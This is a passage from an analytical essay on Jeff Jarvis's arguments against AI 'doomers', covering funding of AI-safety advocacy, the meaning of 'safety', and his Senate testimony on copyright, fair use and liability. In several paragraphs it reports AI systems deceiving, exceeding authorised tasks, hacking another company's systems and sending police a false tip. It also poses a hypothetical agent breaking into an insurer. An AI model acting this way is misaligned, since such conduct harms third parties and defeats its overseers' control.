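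Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL critique, is even further from Jarvis. *Humor and Dread* (Torres, 2026) collects AI blunders for readers' amusement and announces plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute. But Torres has also written that a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time at the present rate of technological development, and Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is closer to some doomers than to Jarvis on the size of the danger, and Jarvis has adopted the TESCREAL critique without the call for a moratorium.

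### Who pays for the alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of AI panic, gave Jarvis another argument when she was a guest on *AI Inside*. She argued that a few wealthy donors close to effective altruism fund much of the work on AI risk. In an earlier Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she had been milder about Altman than about people whose product is the panic itself, among whom she included the effective altruist institutes. She thought Altman at least used apocalyptic talk to market actual products.

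*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026, political committees that favour AI safety had become a major funding force. Their opponents had started with more than $100 million from investors and from Brockman, who stand to profit if regulation is light. Both sides have rich backers, so an argument that discredits one position because of its funding also discredits the other.

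A donor's motives are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't settle whether it is true. Even Andreessen, who has paid for much of the campaign against AI regulation, concedes this. In an essay for his firm, a16z, he accused some advocates of regulation of self-interest, but then wrote that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". The origins of an idea don't settle whether it is true either. AI may be dangerous even if people came to fear it because they read too much science fiction.

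### What companies mean by "safety"

Jarvis's claim that "safety" means different things to different people is well supported. In *AI Factions*, an earlier version of the guide to the midterm money, Gage gives the word a different meaning for each camp, with extinction risk for one and bias and discrimination for another. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a researcher in the field, describes a colleague who said he did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier he might have said the opposite.

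A word whose meaning shifts this much, even among specialists, can confuse the public without anyone intending it. Jarvis says the confusion is deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with his other charge, that the AI leaders are zealots, because zealots usually mean what they say. David Karpf, another critic of the industry, writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that insiders really believe AI might end humanity and that their warnings are more than marketing. He adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it, which seems a sounder position than Jarvis's.

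OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, gives some idea of what "safety" means in practice. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

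Anybody would call those faults unsafe. Barrett (2026) recalls in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that AI agents made by OpenAI had hacked into another company's systems in July. A model that ignored the limits of its task was therefore an immediate danger to customers and strangers, even without superintelligence. Here the private and public meanings of "safety" were the same, and the company gave up a launch for the sake of safety.

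The decision doesn't prove that OpenAI acted against its own interests. A deceptive model is also a bad product, and another break-in would have brought lawsuits and angry legislators, so safety served the company's interests in September. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The charge that company safety is self-serving therefore still holds, but in a weaker form than Jarvis gives it. A harder test would be a model that was dangerous to the public and very profitable to release, and outsiders would know about such a case only if they had access to the company's results.

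Barrett is suspicious of the chief executives for a different reason. He complains that Altman and Amodei talk about the danger as if they were bystanders to something others should prevent. Amodei's September 12 essay, which called for the industry to moderate its pace, did not change Barrett's mind. Barrett has a point, since a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival, and Amodei's request for a common pace makes sense if he believes that.

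### What reporters should cover

Jarvis had criticized the press two months before the glossary, in a September essay called "They're Covering the Wrong AI Story". He complained that the news media "lap up the AI overlords' claims of suprahuman power" and treat the heads of AI companies as intellectuals, though many of them left college early. (Altman did, but Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both have doctorates.) He wanted the media to cover the TESCREAL philosophy and the money and political access of the people who hold it. In a short commentary also titled *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, Downes (2026) called the essay overstated, crude and too long, but "not wrong".

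This is the best form of Jarvis's argument about ideology because it doesn't require the ideology to be false or the doomers to be frauds. Amodei runs one of the most powerful AI companies, and his money helps elect the legislators who will regulate it. His beliefs about the future and about whose welfare counts are as fair a subject for a reporter as a judge's religion or a senator's shareholdings. Brennan's objections don't apply to this argument, and Brennan agrees that outsiders need the assumptions explained.

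Some reporters were already explaining these ideologies. Eleven days after Jarvis's essay appeared, NPR published *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the debate's factions and ideologies that pictures Gebru beside Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton. Jarvis could reply that such pieces are rare, and others agree. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer function.

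But a reporter who covers only the beliefs will leave out how well each side has predicted AI's progress. The historian Rutger Bregman used to side with the sceptics and laughed when ChatGPT could not count the letters in "strawberry". In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he says he changed his mind because the people who sounded insane had been right about AI for ten years, while the reasonable ones kept predicting that it would stop improving. A good record on how fast AI improves is only indirect evidence about whether it will kill anyone, but someone's record is still a better reason to listen to them, or to stop listening, than which of the seven ideologies they hold.

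## His Senate testimony and the policies he favours

On January 10, 2024, Jarvis testified about AI and the future of journalism before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Two weeks earlier, *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training their models on its articles. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three other witnesses: Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast; Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers; and Curtis LeGeyt, head of the National Association of Broadcasters. Jarvis called himself "the odd man out" because the other three all wanted AI companies to pay for the news they used.

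His written testimony is about journalism and copyright, and it mentions neither human extinction nor TESCREAL. He asked the senators not to legislate out of "moral panic", by which he meant the news media's panic about the internet. The testimony matters to his case against the doomers because it contains most of the policies he prefers to theirs.

### Newspapers against radio

Jarvis (2024) began *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis* by answering the *Times*, which had claimed in its lawsuit that strong copyright had protected news gatherers since the nation's founding. He replied that the copyright act of 1790 covered only maps, charts and books, and that copyright did not extend to newspapers until 1909. A law of 1792 let newspapers send each other copies for free, and "scissors editors" cut out and reprinted the stories they liked.

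His main example was radio. In 1933 newspaper publishers forced broadcasters to sign the Biltmore Agreement by threatening to stop printing programme listings. The agreement limited radio to two news updates a day, without advertising, and made stations buy their news from the newspapers' wire services. Commentators could not discuss an event until twelve hours after it happened. The publishers said radio endangered democracy, and Jarvis heard the same tone in the *Times* lawsuit.

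The publishers of 1933 were plainly protecting their income, but radio stations mostly took facts from newspapers, and copyright does not cover facts. LeGeyt (2024), in *Statement of Curtis LeGeyt*, described something closer to copying. When someone asked a well-known AI system for the latest news from Parkersburg, West Virginia, it produced stories that matched a local television station's website almost word for word. LeGeyt spoke for thousands of radio and television stations, so the successors of the radio newcomers in Jarvis's story were now on the publishers' side.

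### A right to read and learn

Jarvis asked the senators whether AI should have the same right as journalists and everyone else to read, learn and use what it has learned. Reporters take facts from each other's work every day. He feared that if Congress made AI companies license everything they read, the precedent might one day restrict reporters too.

Lynch rejected the comparison. In his testimony, published in full in InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies*, he said that companies had built their AI tools with "stolen goods" and that models do not learn as people do. A search engine shows a snippet and a link, whereas a chatbot gives the whole answer and leaves the reader no reason to visit the publisher's site. He wanted Congress to require licences for both training and output. He said this was practical because music societies such as ASCAP already license the work of many owners to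 many users.

Jarvis later conceded that a program has no more rights than a broadcast tower, but his legal argument rests on fair use and doesn't depend on the metaphor. Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. American courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. They tend to favour a "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose.

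Jarvis set out his position in "In the echo chamber", a blog post about the hearing, which the trade site GXpress reprinted as *Why can't we be more like Norway?* (2024). He wrote that teaching a model how the words "White" and "House" relate is transformative, while an application that quotes a paywalled article raises separate questions about how the company got the article and on what terms. He complained that Lynch had conflated the two.

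Federal judges in California have since drawn much the same distinction. In June 2025 William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Another judge ruled for Meta on training that same week. Alsup's ruling on piracy is awkward for Jarvis, who had told the senators he was delighted to find his own books in Books3, a data set of pirated books used to train language models. He can forgive the piracy only on his own behalf, not for the other authors whose books were included.

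Publishers won their most important ruling in September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment, to train a competing search engine for lawyers. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that this was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It was the first appellate ruling on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), but Ross's product did not generate new text as ChatGPT does. Lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning on generative AI almost immediately, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. They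 could argue that a chatbot that answers questions about today's news competes with a newspaper, as Ross did with Westlaw.

The *Times* makes that argument in its own case. In September 2026 it, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule without a trial. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the *Times* says the California authors lost because they never showed that AI output competed with their work. PPC Land reported that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. OpenAI's figure suggests that its chatbot rarely recites an article, but it excludes the paraphrases that people can read instead of going to the newspaper, which were Lynch's main worry.

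In late October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the foundation thinks training is probably fair but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Jarvis had separated these two questions almost three years earlier. Stein had still not ruled in early November.

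### Closing off the web

Jarvis worries about copyright largely because he wants the web to stay open. He told the senators about Common Crawl, a foundation that had archived 250 billion web pages and given them to scholars, who had used them in some 10,000 papers. The *Times* had demanded that the foundation erase the newspaper's entire history from the archive. He argued that if all reliable news goes behind paywalls, only propaganda, spam and lies will be left in public for people and machines to learn from.

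Jarvis thought publishers who objected to training could simply opt out by putting an instruction for web crawlers on their sites. Lynch called this misleading because AI companies had already trained on Condé Nast's work, and the only way to stay out of Google's new AI search was to leave Google search altogether.

The publishers also had a stronger economic argument than Jarvis allowed. Their revenue had fallen by 56 percent since 2014 even though traffic to the top 46 news sites rose by 43 percent, according to *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (Coffey, 2024). Publishers have even more reason to put up paywalls when their readers get answers from chatbots, so unpaid training might close the web just as licensing would.

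Jarvis's own idea for rewarding writers is "creditright", which he conceived after leading discussions on intellectual property for the World Economic Forum in 2012. It would give people the right to credit for contributing to a chain of creative work, whether by inspiring, making, remixing or recommending it. The reward might be money or only the credit. Broadcasters would welcome part of this, since LeGeyt complained repeatedly that AI systems used local stories without naming the station. But credit alone doesn't pay reporters, and television stations were each spending an average of more than $3 million a year on news. Creditright would also be hard to apply to training, because nobody can say which of a billion texts inspired a given sentence. It would work better when a chatbot fetches a particular article and can name it.

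Jarvis looked to Norway for a working alternative. On the morning of the hearing he phoned Sven Størmer Thaulow, the technology chief of the media company Schibsted, who had asked Norwegian publishers to contribute their work freely to a Norwegian language model. Most responded warmly. A national organisation was making one agreement for all of them, with a right to opt out, and early tests suggested that a model built on Norwegian did better than an adapted English one. Jarvis found this far more sensible than two industries lobbying Congress against each other. But the Norwegians were still doing research and had put off deciding on payment until the model went on sale, while OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT.

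### The bargaining bill

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) would have let news organisations negotiate jointly with the largest platforms, which antitrust law normally forbids. Coffey said publishers needed it because two platforms supplied more than 70 percent of the visitors who reached them through other sites. Jarvis called the bill "legislated blackmail". He objected to charging for links and to excluding outlets that earn less than $100,000 a year.

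Lynch said a similar law in Australia had brought journalism an extra $140 million a year and paid for new reporters. Jarvis cited Canada, where Google agreed to pay about $75 million but Meta removed news links from Facebook. Publishers there lost up to a third of their traffic, but Jarvis said Facebook lost none. Such a law brings in money only while the platforms would rather pay than drop the news, so the two cases are compatible. In March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its Australian deals, which favours Jarvis's reading.

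The Judiciary Committee had approved the JCPA in 2023, but neither house passed it, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Who answers for the output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Two members of the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had proposed a bill to deny that protection to generative AI. Coffey supported the idea, arguing that an AI system writes its own words rather than passively hosting other people's. After Blumenthal said no witness in his series of AI hearings had disagreed with the idea, Jarvis said that he did.

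Jarvis distinguishes the company that makes a model, the company that builds an application with it, and the user. Authorities once burned or beheaded printers for what they printed. Later they held booksellers responsible, and finally authors. He thinks holding the maker of a model liable for everything people do with it would repeat the mistake made with printers. He generally places responsibility on the user who asks for something harmful or fails to check the result.

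Jarvis used the example of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who had passed on court cases invented by Google's chatbot, Bard. Jarvis mainly blamed Cohen for not checking them, but allowed that Google might share the blame if it had led Cohen to think Bard worked like a search engine. He made a larger concession when a senator asked about a platform that used AI to create defamatory content. According to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), he answered that Meta would then be the creator and liable like any other publisher. Coffey gave a similar reason for denying AI the protection of Section 230.

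His approach has a problem when no user intended the harm. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is an easy case, since Anthropic was both maker and user. Suppose a dentist rents an AI agent from a small software firm, which built it on a large company's model. The dentist asks it to sort out unpaid bills, and it breaks into an insurer's computers. The dentist intended nothing improper, and the small firm may have had no means of testing for such behaviour. If liability falls on the user, the dentist pays for a crime he didn't foresee, and the company best able to prevent similar crimes has little reason to do so.

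The history of printing doesn't help in the dentist's case. Society could move the blame from printers to authors because authors had decided what the words should be, but no person decided on the break-in. The break-in is more like an injury caused by a press than a libel printed on one. Jarvis is right to argue in "Demote the doomsters" that strict liability for makers would favour rich companies that can afford the insurance. Bengio and his colleagues proposed limiting liability to harm that the maker could have foreseen and prevented, which would reduce that advantage without leaving the dentist to pay.

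### "No sense of fact"

Jarvis told the senators at the hearing that it was irresponsible to use language models where facts matter, because they have "no sense of fact; they only predict words". CNET and Gannett had already published machine-written articles full of errors. He preferred uses such as translation, or transcribing a hundred school-board meetings so that a reporter could ask how many boards were discussing book bans.

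His advice is sounder than his explanation. In the same testimony he called AI excellent at translation and said language models were good at summarising a limited set of documents. Facts matter in both tasks, since a translation that turns an acquittal into a conviction does harm. So a system that only predicts words can often state facts accurately, at least when it has the right text to work from.

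A model is less dependable without such a text, because it can write just as fluently whether or not it learned the fact in training. The cases Bard invented looked real enough for Cohen to pass them on. So a reporter still has to check what a model writes, as Jarvis said, even if it is usually right.

### Capture and doom

Jarvis wants to replace the laws he opposes with covenants, which are promises that technologists, scholars, media, users and governments make to one another. He does not explain what happens to anyone who breaks one. He asks governments to protect speech and assembly online, avoid splitting the internet along national borders, encourage competition and act only on "rational proof of harms". He wants companies to share models and data as open source, and he would support small local news outlets over newspaper chains owned by hedge funds. He also wants scholars from the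 humanities and social sciences to help decide what AI is for.

The policies Jarvis favours are linked by his fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He thinks publishers tried it with the JCPA, and that AI companies try it when they talk of doom. In "Demote the doomsters" he imagines an AI executive boasting that his machine will destroy worlds and then adding, "let me write the laws that will govern what I do." If governments respond to the fear of extinction with costly licences and tests, only the richest companies will be able to comply, and open-source rivals will disappear.

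The US Department of Justice now makes a similar argument about copyright. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI case, warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, and that most of the money would go to old media companies. At the hearing, Jarvis had likewise worried about "small open-source efforts to compete with Big Tech companies", as Weiss reported in *No excuse for AI to pilfer news content, media tells Senate*. But free training material also saves OpenAI and Google a great deal of money. On copyright, Jarvis sides with the companies whose leaders he calls cultists, which at least shows that he doesn't choose his positions by asking who benefits.

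The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to write rules carefully, for instance by exempting small developers, but a weak reason to have no rules.

His demand for proof of harm depends more directly on his rejection of doom. Waiting for proof works in a dispute about links or radio bulletins, because Congress can see who suffers and then change the law. Aviation regulators instead require manufacturers to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Proof of extinction would come too late, so a government that took the risk seriously would have to act on weaker evidence, such as test results.

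Mistakes are even harder to correct with open-source release, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot recall it, and any of them can remove its guardrails. Open-source release does protect small developers from the large companies, and the risk is modest if AI is about as dangerous as print.
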